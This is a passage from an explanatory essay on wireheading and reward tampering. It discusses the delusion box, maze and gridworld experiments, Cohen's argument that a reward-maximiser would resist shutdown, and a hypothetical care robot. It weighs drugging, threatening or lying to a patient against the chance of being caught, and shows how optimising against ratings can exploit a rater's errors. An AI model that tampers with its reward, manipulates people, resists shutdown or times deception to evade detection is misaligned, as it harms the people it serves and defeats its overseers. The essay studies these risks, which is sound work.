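which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that can get an average reward r̄ of 0.6 without the box will use the box by the time it is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists (1/1.4 ≈ 0.71). If r̄ is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent (1/1.1 ≈ 0.91). The threshold is below 1 whenever r̄ is below 1, so if the evidence for the box keeps growing, raising r̄ within that range only delays the switch.

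The agent may well switch earlier than this. The calculation assumes that an agent without the box could earn the maximum of 1. If it would earn only 0.6 without the box either way, using the box is better once P is above 0.6. The calculation also compares relying on the box for good with never touching it, but an agent could try it for one step and look at the result.

The goal-seeker's weights halve with every step, so reaching its goal after n steps is worth 2^−n. Its goal is a sensory one, such as the series of images it would see on reaching the top of a mountain. Suppose the shortest series that counts as success takes 10 steps to play, and really climbing the mountain takes 15. The box is then worth at least P × 2^−10 and the climb is worth 2^−15, so the agent uses the box when

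P > 2^−15 / 2^−10 = 2^−5 = 1/32

A suspicion of just over 3 per cent is enough. If the climb took 11 steps, the agent would have to be more than 50 per cent sure, and if it took 10, the box would offer no advantage at all. So the goal-seeker is tempted by the time it saves. (Hibbard and Omohundro argue that an agent whose goal concerned the mountain itself would refuse the box.)

The prediction-seeker could try to learn how the world works, but it would make many mistakes on the way. Each mistake rules out possibilities that held at least half of the remaining probability. If the true world started with a probability of 2^−1000, learning it exactly could take about 1,000 mistakes. If all the worlds with a delusion box started with a combined probability of 2^−20, the agent would need only about 20 mistakes to work out that it is in one of them. Once it thinks this more likely than not, it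 can have the box show endless zeros and never make another mistake.

With the same numbers, the knowledge-seeker behaves differently. By playing with the box, it can rule out every world that doesn't have one, which lowers the probability of the remaining worlds from 1 to 2^−20. After that it learns nothing more from the box, because it sees only what it wrote itself. If it looks at the world instead, it can lower that probability further, towards 2^−1000, so it will not rely on the box for long. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

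This conclusion is hard to accept as practical advice. The knowledge-seeker does pursue the goal its designers gave it, but that goal is to learn, and most people want an AI to do something else. If the hospital used one as a care robot, it would be interested in the patient as a source of information and might learn more from her if her hip healed badly.

Curiosity can also go wrong. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small working approximations of such agents that move around a grid in a web browser. In one demonstration, a tile next to the agent's starting point gave off random observations. Two agents that sought out whatever they found hardest to predict, and were closely related to Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, stayed there and watched the noise. A third agent, which sought to reduce its own uncertainty about the world, ignored the tile and explored normally. Ring and Orseau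 avoid this problem because their worlds are deterministic programs, with no true randomness.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with what they call "arguments", acknowledging that theorems and proofs would be more rigorous. Given the set-up, the reward-maximiser's threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute. The argument about the knowledge-seeker is looser. It covers an agent that already knows which world it is in, and they only expect an agent that is still learning to behave in much the same way.

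### The blue tile

Aslanides also built a demonstration of wireheading. The agent walks through a maze looking for a dispenser that gives 100 points, and loses a point for each step. A blue tile elsewhere in the maze changes the agent's senses so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10^16, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The agent, which can plan six steps ahead, explored normally until the blue tile was within that range, then gave up on the dispenser and went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

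Majha and colleagues extended this program to four kinds of tampering, in which the tile overwrites the reward signal, rewrites the reward function, replaces the agent's observations with images of reward dispensers, or rewrites the function that produces the observations. In grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20, agents that planned far enough ahead consistently tampered, though those with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity.

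These experiments illustrate wireheading more than they test for it. The agents in the study by Majha and colleagues knew from the start where everything except the dispenser was, so they didn't have to discover the tile. In the original demonstration, the tile gave a hundred trillion times as much reward as the dispenser, so it would have been surprising if a competent planner had ignored it. Still, the result supports the idea that wireheading takes some foresight, since the weaker planners missed the tile.

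Nothing in the maze could undo the tile's effect, so once the agent had stepped on the tile, it had no reason to do anything else. A real agent's operators might notice that it had stopped working and switch it off.

### Would it simply stop?

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, gave the optimistic view its best-known form when he tweeted that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward function. He called this the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek. Handelman (2018) reposted the tweet that April in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*, and people have discussed it seriously since.

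*The Lebowski Theorem*, a post that tries to make the case as charitably as possible, describes an AI that counts smiles through a camera. Yudkowsky had warned that such an AI might convert everything within reach into tiny smiling faces. But an AI able to do this could surely feed pictures of smiles into its camera or add to the counter directly. Either would be faster and less likely to fail. For almost any catastrophe an AI might cause in pursuit of its score, there seems to be an easier way to get the score without harming anyone.

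The usual reply is that an AI would understand that hacking its counter doesn't achieve its goal. The post gives the optimist a good answer. If an AI understands its goal well enough to reject every sophisticated way of cheating, its designers should also be able to make it understand "don't kill anyone". If it understands the goal poorly enough to cause a catastrophe, it should be at least as likely to cheat. The post also offers the pessimist's response, which is that designers will have many chances to get the goal wrong, and one bad failure could be enough.

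Some wireheaded agents would be harmless. Tomasik (2014) expects that a simple learner that discovered wireheading by accident would get stuck, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. Tomasik thinks that agents with a good model of the world would mostly avoid wireheading, and that these could still be dangerous, because controlling resources would help with almost any goal. The essay is openly speculative, but a recent experiment fits Tomasik's prediction for simple learners.

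In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a small puzzle in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to grasp things and to open doors. The needs grew over time, and relieving them brought extra reward. Some agents had one more action, a button that reset all three needs to zero. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the puzzle, compared with only 2 of 80 with it. In a second puzzle, the figures were 20 of 20 without the button and 0 of 20 with it.

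The agents had nothing to gain by abandoning the puzzle. Each of the three needs started at 0.5, and Metoyer measured the agent's total drive as the sum of their squares, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The extra reward at each step was the fall in this drive. Over an attempt, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so pressing the button could never earn more than 0.75 in total. In all 200 layouts of each puzzle that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and reaching the goal. The trained agents instead ended up acting almost at random. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each press, they solved the puzzle in every run.

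So these agents were harmless because they learned badly. A better learner would have pressed the button and then carried on with the task. The experiment therefore supports the Lebowski view for weak learners, but not for the superintelligent ones that Bach's tweet is about.

One reader of the charitable post pointed out that "harder" is also a strange word to apply to a machine. People avoid effort because it is unpleasant or because they need the energy for something else. A program that maximises reward avoids effort only if effort lowers its reward, so it chooses a difficult plan over an easy one if the difficult plan brings even slightly more reward. The same reader added that even people don't always choose the easiest pleasure, since many pursue goals that are far harder to reach than a supply of drugs.

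Another reader argued that an AI that openly hacks its reward will be useless to its owners, who will turn it off within days. But if it first builds another AI to protect its reward, it could keep that reward at the maximum until the sun burns out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already warned that an agent which finds an easy way to hack its reward won't be inclined to stop. The paper adds that if a person takes part in producing the reward, the agent may have a reason to coerce or harm that person.

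Even if the AI just sits there, as optimists expect, its owners will still want the work done, so they will probably make the hack harder and try again. Each repair removes an easy way to get the reward, and after enough repairs the easiest way left might be harmful.

### Something to lose

Ring and Orseau examined this situation in the second half of their paper by moving the agent's code into the world, where the agent or anything else can rewrite it. They compared the reward-maximiser with a *survival agent*, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

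Their argument covers a simple case with two conditions. First, the agent's code can only be the original or that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0. Second, the agent can falsify the reward without changing the rest of each observation, so it still sees the real world.

Under these conditions, an optimal reward-maximiser sets the box to show 1 and receives 1 for as long as its code is intact. If something replaces the code, the simpleton takes over and the reward drops to 0. The survival agent's scoring rule gives the same values, 1 while the code is intact and 0 otherwise. The two agents also weight the future in the same way, so they make the same choices.

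Suppose the reward-maximiser looks 100 steps ahead, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will permanently replace its code. It can expect about 63 units of reward, or 100 if it removes the danger. The box gives the full reward at every step, whatever the agent does with the other half of its action, so the agent loses no reward by defending itself and has no other way to increase its reward. Even a very small improvement in its chances of survival would therefore determine what it does.

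Ring and Orseau note that the comparison with human drug use is imperfect, because the reward-maximiser falsifies only its reward and can still reason and take in information. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations with false ones, so they can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau think that the goal-seeker might first hide, eliminate threats or negotiate until it is safe enough to use the box for as long as it needs, or that it might pursue its goal without using the box. The prediction-seeker has a harder problem, because it can't learn about a threat without making some prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also tries to stay alive, but only so that it can keep learning.

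This is a real objection to the Lebowski view, because it shows that an agent can have all the reward it wants and still have a reason to act. But the result applies only to an agent that already knows how its world works. Ring and Orseau merely think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would end up the same. The result also doesn't establish what survival requires. If nobody wants to alter the agent, or if hiding is the safest option, an agent that cares only about survival could be quiet. Ring and Orseau show that such an agent may also become timid. If the world deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it tries a certain action, the agent will eventually stop trying that action and never find out if it later becomes safe.

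### Guarding the signal

Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that people would lose a struggle with such an agent. Their agent has adopted the proximal model, on which reward is whatever number the camera records. In the Hear This Idea interview, the interviewer objects, much as Bach might, that changing a line of code must be easier than taking over the world. Cohen agrees, but says that an agent that sets its reward to the maximum today can foresee that people will switch it off tomorrow. To keep its reward there for long, it also has to stop them.

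The agent also faces threats other than people, such as a comet that could destroy the computer. In Cohen's example, an agent could raise its chance of a million years of maximum reward from 1 − 10^−6 to 1 − 10^−7. If failure means losing the whole million years, this precaution cuts its expected loss from one year of reward to about five weeks. A person might decide that so small a risk wasn't worth the trouble, but Cohen sees no obvious way to build this reluctance into an agent, so the agent would take the precaution and then look for another.

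The agent would use all the energy it could get to build what Cohen calls a "fortress" around its reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this would leave people no energy to grow food. This could happen even if the agent had no hostility towards people.

For this argument to hold, the agent must care about the distant future, which isn't necessary for wireheading. Suppose the care robot counts only the next five days of reward, and a defence against being switched off would take it a month to build. Building the defence would add nothing to the reward it counts, while tapping 10 on the tablet this evening would still bring reward. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as the argument predicts, and says developers already use such agents. A short-sighted agent can wirehead and be nearly harmless,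 though it might still do something drastic if that brought reward within five days.

The agent also has to be capable of winning. If it does anything alarming and fails, people switch it off and it gets no more reward. Cohen therefore doubts that the argument works for agents that are only somewhat advanced, since their best plan may be to do the job they were given. This makes the dispute hard to settle by observation, because an agent that would never fight for its reward could behave exactly like one that is too weak to try.

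Cohen thinks other AIs could not keep such an agent in check if they also maximise reward. The most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could each contribute to a comet defence that protects them both. The interviewer then proposes giving one agent the goal of frustrating the other. Cohen compares this to two people who throw basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides of a court and hope that the balls collide every time, even though one will score as soon as the other slips.

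The interviewer points out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, which is some reason to doubt the assumption that an advanced agent could probably do it. Cohen agrees that it is hard, and the comet example does not support the assumption.

### Can reward ever be safe?

The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent can ever finish securing its reward. If one action guaranteed the maximum reward forever, the agent would have no reason to prefer any later action to another, and so no reason to fight anyone. The agent on the blue tile is in this position. Such an agent wouldn't necessarily stop acting, because it still has to pick an action, and Aslanides's agents picked at random.

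Nothing in the physical world comes with such a guarantee. The agent can always reduce the risk a little further, at least until the remaining improvements are too small for it to estimate. Even if it could edit its own memory, it wouldn't expect to gain by deleting its knowledge of the danger, because it judges the plan before carrying it out, when it still knows that forgetting about a comet doesn't move the comet. The interviewer suggests that the agent could instead forget every occasion on which it missed a reward. Cohen replies that no model of the world that fits the agent's experience would predict more reward from doing this.

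How much an agent gains by protecting its reward depends on whether the total is limited. Ring and Orseau's agent can receive up to 1 at every step, so it always gains by surviving longer. The needs in Metoyer's experiment can provide at most 0.75 in total, however long the attempt lasts, so an agent that cared only about them would gain very little by guarding the button for a thousand extra steps. Designers might be able to weaken the motive that Cohen describes by limiting total reward in this way. Metoyer's experiment did not test this, because its agents couldn't be switched off.

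Designers could also try to encourage the agent to do less by penalizing it for the energy it uses. A small penalty would outweigh Cohen's tiny improvements in safety, just as a penalty of 0.1 was enough to stop Metoyer's agents from abandoning the puzzle. But those agents could reset only their needs and had no way to cancel the penalty. An agent that controls its whole reward signal can set the energy penalty to zero before it starts building.

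## How is wireheading oneself linked to wireheading other people?

An agent in a delusion box interferes only with its own senses. The care robot that drugs its patient's tea interferes with somebody else, and to do that it needs a fairly accurate picture of the world. Both produce a measurement without the thing it was supposed to measure. Even so, an AI sensible enough to refuse the box might still drug the tea. A weaker inference does hold in the opposite direction, from leaving the tea alone to refusing the box.

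### One chain, five possible goals

The care robot's reward comes at the end of a chain of causes:

her life goes well → she feels well → she reports it → the tablet records her report → the program stores a number as reward

On an ordinary day all five rise and fall together, so the robot may take any of them for its goal. Anything earlier in the chain is then only a means to that goal, and the robot can skip it if there is a better one. For example, a robot whose goal is that she feels well will mend her hip if that is the best way to make her feel well, but not otherwise. Anything later in the chain matters to the robot only as evidence about the goal, or because its owners look at it.

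| The robot's goal | Its shortcut | What it can do without | Shortcuts that would not achieve the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The stored number | Overwrites the number | The tablet, her report, her feelings, her recovery | None |
| The tablet's record | Fakes a tap on the tablet | Her report, her feelings, her recovery | Overwriting the number |
| Her report | Threatens her until she taps 10 | Her feelings, her recovery | Overwriting the number, faking the tap |
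| Her feeling well | Drugs her, or tells her falsely that her hip has healed | Her recovery | Overwriting the number, faking the tap, forcing the report |
| Her life going well | None, so it has to help her | Nothing | All of the above |

When people talk about an AI wireheading itself, they usually mean that it overwrites the number or fakes the tap. Drugging or deceiving the patient is wireheading others. Threatening the patient falls in between, because it produces a report of pleasure without any pleasure.

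The last column matters most for what follows. A robot that wants the patient to feel well would drug her, but it gains nothing by faking the tablet. A real agent might have several of these goals at once, in which case the table describes only what each goal contributes.

### People as part of the measuring process

An agent whose reward function is trained on people's feedback can tamper with its reward by influencing those people. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) describe reward tampering as an agent changing its objective to match the world, instead of changing the world to match its objective. The agent might stop people from giving feedback while it continues to exploit a flaw, or manipulate them into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting them. Everitt and Hutter call this *feedback tampering* and treat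 it as one of three kinds of reward tampering, alongside changing the reward function itself and falsifying its input.

They also give a test for when an agent has a motive to tamper, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The agent has a tampering incentive towards anything on a path from one of its actions to its reward, unless every path from that thing to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions. In that case, the agent only has a reason to make the thing more informative.

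The exception is useful for thinking about people. Suppose the robot asks the patient which exercises hurt, and her answer affects its reward only by guiding what it does next. The robot then gains from a truthful answer. But if its reward depends on a number she enters in the evening, it gains from a high number, true or not. It therefore has a reason to corrupt the number she enters, but not her answer about the exercises. Even someone who only provides information isn't entirely safe, though, because Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent eager for information might interrogate someone by force.

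The test can reveal a motive to influence the patient, but the designers still have to specify which influences they would accept. A good lunch and a drug both act on her mood, so the diagram has the same arrow for both.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant might get the user hooked on addictive games, because someone who mainly wants to play a game is easy to predict and therefore easy to please. The user would then sincerely give it higher ratings. It might also persuade the user that the services it can easily automate are the important ones, or that a source critical of the assistant isn't trustworthy. *REALab* deals with this by defining the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation".

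REALab is a simulated 3D world that stores the reward in physical objects the agent can push around. Usually these are two blocks, and the reward is the distance between them along one axis. If the agent moves one block, the error lasts only until the next reward is written, but moving the other, which serves as the base, makes every later reward wrong too. People can also be corrupted temporarily or lastingly. A drug wears off by morning, but a patient who has learned to care only about being soothed will keep giving a rating of 10 to a robot that only soothes them.

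Researchers disagree on whether to call the milder cases "tampering". *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves the term for deep and lasting changes, such as a change in someone's values, and uses "feedback gaming" when an agent exploits a weakness the user already has. The paper concedes that the mathematics allows either description. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) treats a recommender that shifts its users' interests as causally quite distinct from an agent that changes its reward function. Kumar and colleagues think the difference matters less, because corrupting a function and corrupting each of its outputs are equivalent if the agent receives identical feedback.

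Whether a robot flatters a patient or changes what she wants makes no difference to the robot's reward, but it matters a lot to the patient and to anyone trying to repair the damage. If the hospital finds that the robot has been flattering her, it can switch the robot off and trust her answers the next day. If the robot has changed what she wants, the hospital still can't trust her answers after switching it off.

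### The nanny that hallucinates

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that a powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Loosemore attacked this kind of scenario as logically incoherent in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, and a long argument followed about whether such a machine would recognise its mistake.

Suppose a nanny AI is told to "make humans happy" and plans to wirehead everyone. Before doing so, it realizes that it could more easily rewrite its own sensory code to hallucinate as many wireheaded humans as possible. It would be easier still to put the largest possible number into its memory. Neither shortcut would wirehead any humans or make them happier.

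Each of the nanny's plans achieves a different goal, but the joke works because each looks like an easier way to get the same thing. The drip achieves "people feel pleasure", the hallucination achieves "I perceive people feeling pleasure", and the stored number achieves only "my counter is high". A nanny that moves from one plan to the next has either changed its goal on the way or had the counter as its goal from the start, in which case the drip was only a clumsy way to raise the counter.

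Someone who wants quiet can put in earplugs when a baby cries. Someone who wants the baby to stop being unhappy might give it something sweet. Earplugs are less trouble, but the second person won't use them, because they leave the baby as it was. (The sweet may also leave whatever was wrong with the baby as it was.)

The story describes one possible agent, whose goal is at the very end of the chain, so it doesn't show that every nanny who considers using a drip would do the same.

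### Would an agent too sensible to fool itself also refuse to fool us?

The argument is roughly that an agent that refuses the delusion box understands the difference between a signal and what the signal represents. Such an agent would also see that a drugged smile isn't happiness, so it wouldn't drug people to make them smile.

The first half has good support. *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes Omohundro's example of a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. The machine could increase the count directly, but it evaluates plans with a model of the world, and in that model, increasing the count doesn't win any games. A version of itself that spent its time raising the count would win fewer games, so the machine will protect the count from tampering, including its own.

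*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) reaches the same conclusion for agents whose utility function scores the state of a world model instead of the observations. Hibbard also argues from introspection. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, which he values now.

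A commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore's online version of the argument, proposes a nanny programmed to make human brain chemistry resemble a state taken from training data. We can suppose that this nanny evaluates plans exactly as Omohundro's chess machine does, but with a different goal.

The agent considers hallucinating a world of happy people, but rejects the plan because its model predicts that nobody's brain chemistry would change. It rejects storing a large number for the same reason. It accepts the drip because its model predicts that billions of brains would reach the target state and stay there.

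The nanny reached both answers by the same method of evaluation, and its reasoning is consistent. It knows that people on a drip have stopped seeing their friends, but it gives that fact no weight because its goal covers only brain chemistry. It will also guard its sensors, since it needs accurate readings to find anyone not yet on the drip. The habit that was supposed to protect people therefore makes the nanny more thorough in drugging them.

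Hibbard refuses methamphetamine because he values his health and his marriage. A nanny that valued those things for other people would refuse to drug them too, but being accurate about its own senses doesn't give it those values. Another commenter on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* objects to describing the nanny as having good intentions, because wanting to make us happy is "a completely distinct thing from actually doing what is good". Tomasik similarly thinks that even if AIs don't fool themselves, specifying the content of their goals will remain extremely difficult.

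The same gap appears in attempts to design agents. *Stable Pointers to Value II* separates an "easy problem" of wireheading from a "hard" one. In the easy problem, an agent hacks the source of its reward. A designer can remove the motive by having the agent judge future plans with its present utility function, as the chess machine does. In the hard problem, the utility function has to refer to something like how much a person likes the plan. The post argues that this is usually open to manipulation, "often to the point of wireheading".

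Its example is an AI that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. One version judges its success by its camera image, so it can fool itself by playing a video of bridge-building. An improved version judges by its model of the physical world, so the video should not fool it. But, as with the strawberry, its goal may turn out to be whatever people label as a bridge, and it could then pursue that goal by fooling the people who do the labelling. One reader of the post imagined such an AI making stimuli that "would hack your brain if you were alive to see them".

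*An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs* argues that several of the designs Everitt and Hutter analyse may have a motive to tamper with people's beliefs once the diagram includes those beliefs as something the agent can change. This may be true even of a design with no motive for reward tampering. The post calls itself a rough sketch and reports no experiments.

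Part of the original argument still holds. An agent that sees through its own illusions probably has the knowledge to see through ours, so if it drugged people, ignorance probably wouldn't be the reason. How it uses that knowledge depends on which link of the chain it cares about. One reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* suggested that an AI will look for the easiest way of hacking its reward that it doesn't perceive as hacking. For a nanny whose goal is pleasure, the drip is the easiest hack that it wouldn't perceive as one.

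### Would an agent willing to drug people always drug itself instead?

This is the Lebowski view applied to the nanny. Putting everybody on a drip would take factories, pumps, and some way of dealing with people who object, while changing a number in its own memory would take the nanny almost no effort.

The nanny that wants a certain brain chemistry is a counterexample here as well. One method can be called "easier" than another only if both achieve the same thing. Storing a number, however easy, scores zero because it doesn't put anyone's brain into the target state.

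The same agent is a counterexample to both claims because they are almost logically equivalent. If every agent that would drug people would also fool itself, then no agent that refused to fool itself would drug people. The reasons behind the claims are different, since one is about understanding and the other is about effort.

A defender of the Lebowski view can reply that such a nanny will never exist. The proponent in *The Lebowski Theorem* asks why an AI would care about the "real" goal when its designers explicitly reward it for the proxy. On this view, training always moves the goal to the number at the end of the chain. That claim needs evidence. Cohen's argument supports it for very capable agents that keep learning what their reward depends on. It is doubtful for other systems, since training has sometimes left an agent with a goal, such as running to the right, that was neither the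 intended one nor the reward.

Even a nanny that wants only the number may have to influence people to get it. The claim assumes that it can reach its own memory more easily than it can reach us. Designers can put the memory on another machine, behind passwords and alarms, but they can't do much to protect a patient who lives with the robot and drinks the tea it makes.

### The link that survives

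An agent whose goal is the stored number has no objection to any shortcut in the table. It will overwrite the number, fake the tap, threaten the patient or drug her, whichever is easiest. So if an agent wants the signal enough to fool itself to get it, that goal gives it no reason to spare other people. The reverse does not hold, because an agent that would drug the whole population may still refuse to deceive its own senses.

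This is an inference from the chain, not an experimental result. The agent might also have a separate goal, such as not harming anyone, that rules out some shortcuts. And one instance of cheating doesn't show where in the chain the agent's goal lies. For example, a robot that wants the patient to feel well might still fake the score on the tablet if a low score would make the hospital switch the robot off before it could give her more of the drug.

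Still, the asymmetry has a practical use. If the hospital catches its robot tapping the tablet at night, locking the tablet away would be a poor response on its own. The robot probably cares about something at or beyond the tablet, and with the tablet out of reach, the patient is the easiest remaining way to influence that thing.

### When does manipulating people pay?

For an agent that wants only reward, a person is one way among several of getting it. Whether the agent manipulates her depends on what that earns and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose the care robot wants only reward, and honest care earns it an average of 0.6 a day. Each dishonest option earns r a day, but at the end of every day there is a probability q that the staff find out and switch the robot off for good. Over T days it can expect a total reward of

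r × (1 − (1 − q)^T) / q

The rewards and probabilities below are illustrative guesses.

| What the robot does | Reward per day (r) | Daily chance of detection (q) | Expected total over 30 days | Expected total over 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cares for her honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| Overwrites the number | 1 | 20% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Taps the tablet at night | 1 | 10% | 9.6 | 4.1 |
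| Threatens her | 1 | 25% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Drugs her tea | 0.95 | 5% | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| Tells her falsely that her hip is healing well | 0.8 | 1% | 20.8 | 3.9 |

A robot that looks 30 days ahead will lie to the patient about her hip. The lie earns it less reward each day than any other form of cheating, but the staff are unlikely to notice it, because a care robot is supposed to say encouraging things. A robot that looks only five days ahead loses less by being switched off, so the drug is its best option. Short-sighted agents may be less inclined to defend their reward against interference, but here the short-sighted robot does the patient more direct harm.

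The hospital's security measures also affect who gets hurt. If the chance of catching the robot overwriting the number fell below about 2.7 per cent a day, the robot would overwrite it and leave the patient's mind alone. Guarding only the program therefore gives the robot a reason to target the patient's mind instead. If a visiting nurse checked the robot's claims about the hip and raised the chance of detecting the lie from 1 to 3 per cent, the lie would be worth only 16.0, and the robot would choose honest care.

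Kumar and colleagues list conditions that make tampering more likely, and several of them help explain why the lie is hard to catch. One is that the feedback is closely tied to the task. A robot that stacks boxes can do its job without going near its supervisor, but a robot that has to talk to its supervisor will influence her whether or not it is trying to. Another is that a single action can do a lot, since an agent that acts through high-level instructions may need only one step to start a long manipulation. A more capable agent will also find more ways to tamper and recognise sooner which ones increase its reward.

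Language lets an agent influence people a great deal with little effort. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) raises particular concern about feedback tampering by systems that talk, because language can be so effective at manipulating human judgement. It also describes an agent persuading a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as open access to the internet. That would amount to lowering every chance of detection in the table at once.

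Asking people first doesn't necessarily help. Loosemore suggests that an AI could survey a sample of people before carrying out any plan that would force something on them. But Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an intelligent agent can predict the answer to a question like "Should I do action A?" If it expects an answer it doesn't want, it may not ask, or it may phrase the question to get a different answer. The care robot could do this without lying, by asking "Are you feeling a little better today?"

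An agent with a motive to manipulate people may not do it, because it also has to discover that manipulation works. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* makes this point about recommenders. If shifting users' interests would raise the reward, a system can learn to do it, but it won't necessarily do so. We would have to measure deployed systems to find out whether they have learned it.

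Three agents in REALab, whose job was to collect apples, provide some evidence on how the motive depends on the type of feedback. An agent trained on ordinary reward went straight to the blocks that stored its reward and carried them off, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on how good each action was and chose whichever was rated best at that moment. It collected apples until one happened to lie next to the blocks, then picked up the blocks and carried them around.

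The third agent shows what judging actions one at a time can and can't prevent. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends this kind of feedback because it removes the motive for slow manipulation. If users rate each action instead of their overall satisfaction, training doesn't favour an action for making them easier to please next month. But it still rewards an action that distorts its own rating. The care robot would no longer gain by gradually teaching the patient to expect less, but it would still gain from a lie that pleases her before she rates it. *Alignment of Language Agents* suggests that someone other than the person talking to the agent could do the rating, which would help as long as the agent couldn't influence the rater too.

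The hospital could also make honesty more rewarding. If honest care earned more than about 0.69 a day, it would beat every other option over 30 days. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes giving an AI what it wants when that takes few resources. Even satisfying an AI that wanted its behaviour reinforced could take fairly few resources, provided it didn't mind whether the reinforced copy was the one doing important work. Redwood Research acknowledges that an AI treated this way might try less hard, and that the method stops being safe once AIs are vastly more powerful than people. In the table, greater power would mean a lower chance of detection. With no chance of detection, overwriting the number would earn the full 30, and honest care could at best equal it.

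## How can a stimulus score higher than the thing it imitates?

The care robot talks to its patient every evening before she picks up the tablet to give her rating. If it tries enough tones of voice and keeps the one that earns the highest rating, it will probably settle on a tone that she rates much higher than its benefit to her warrants. This can happen without the robot having a theory of her psychology or lying to her.

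### The winner's error

Suppose that her rating of a tone is

S = V + E

where V is the tone's true value (how much it helps her recover) and E is her error about it. Her ear for voices comes from a lifetime of ordinary conversation, so for ordinary tones the errors average out to zero. To keep the sums easy, ignore the limits of the tablet's scale, and let V and E vary independently along bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

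A tone that the robot picks at random has an expected error of zero. The top-scoring tone doesn't, because a tone can score highly by being good or by being overrated, and the winner is usually a bit of both. With equal spreads, half of the winner's score is error on average. If m(n) is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve, the winner's expected error is

m(n) / √2

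which grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n. That is slow, but it never stops. A better judge helps a great deal: if her errors had a standard deviation of only 0.1, error would make up about 1 per cent of the winner's score.

As the robot tries more tones, the winner's true value rises along with its error, so the robot helps her more, though less than you would expect from the ratings. This changes if a few tones have errors far outside the usual range. Suppose one tone in 10,000 is a fluke that does her no good but scores 10 on this scale. An ordinary tone almost never scores that high, so a fluke wins whenever the robot comes across one.

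| Tones tried | Winner's average score, no flukes | Part of that score that is error | Winner's average true value, with flukes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | Almost 0 |

When flukes are possible, the patient does best if the robot stops after roughly 1,000 tones. A test on 100 tones would probably contain no flukes, so her ratings would look trustworthy.

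If the robot's tone of voice makes her overrate it, asking her again doesn't help, because the tone will have the same effect each time. Averaging her ratings over several evenings only reduces random errors, such as slips of the finger. A second listener would help if she made different errors.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar but much more general result for an agent that maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, almost any such proxy leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces something valuable, much like stopping at 1,000 tones. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent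 robot that maximises a reward from an untrained network will rearrange the world into whatever scores highest.

A designer could avoid this by putting enough information into the proxy, but Marklund and colleagues show that the amount would have to be impractically large. Their result depends on the proxy staying fixed and on the agent finding the proxy's maximum. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and designers could usually repair the objective.

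### Nothing to lock

The winning tone doesn't change any part of the measuring process, unlike the drugged tea, the faked tap or the rewritten program. It would still score 10 if the hospital put the tablet in a safe and guarded the program perfectly.

An agent that refuses to deceive itself, like Omohundro's chess machine, can still pursue a superstimulus, because the superstimulus really exists. Tinbergen's birds, for example, could see the fake egg clearly. If an agent's idea of its goal covers the substitute as well as the real thing, it can model the world accurately and correctly conclude that making more of the substitute achieves the goal as it understands it.

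### The smiling faces

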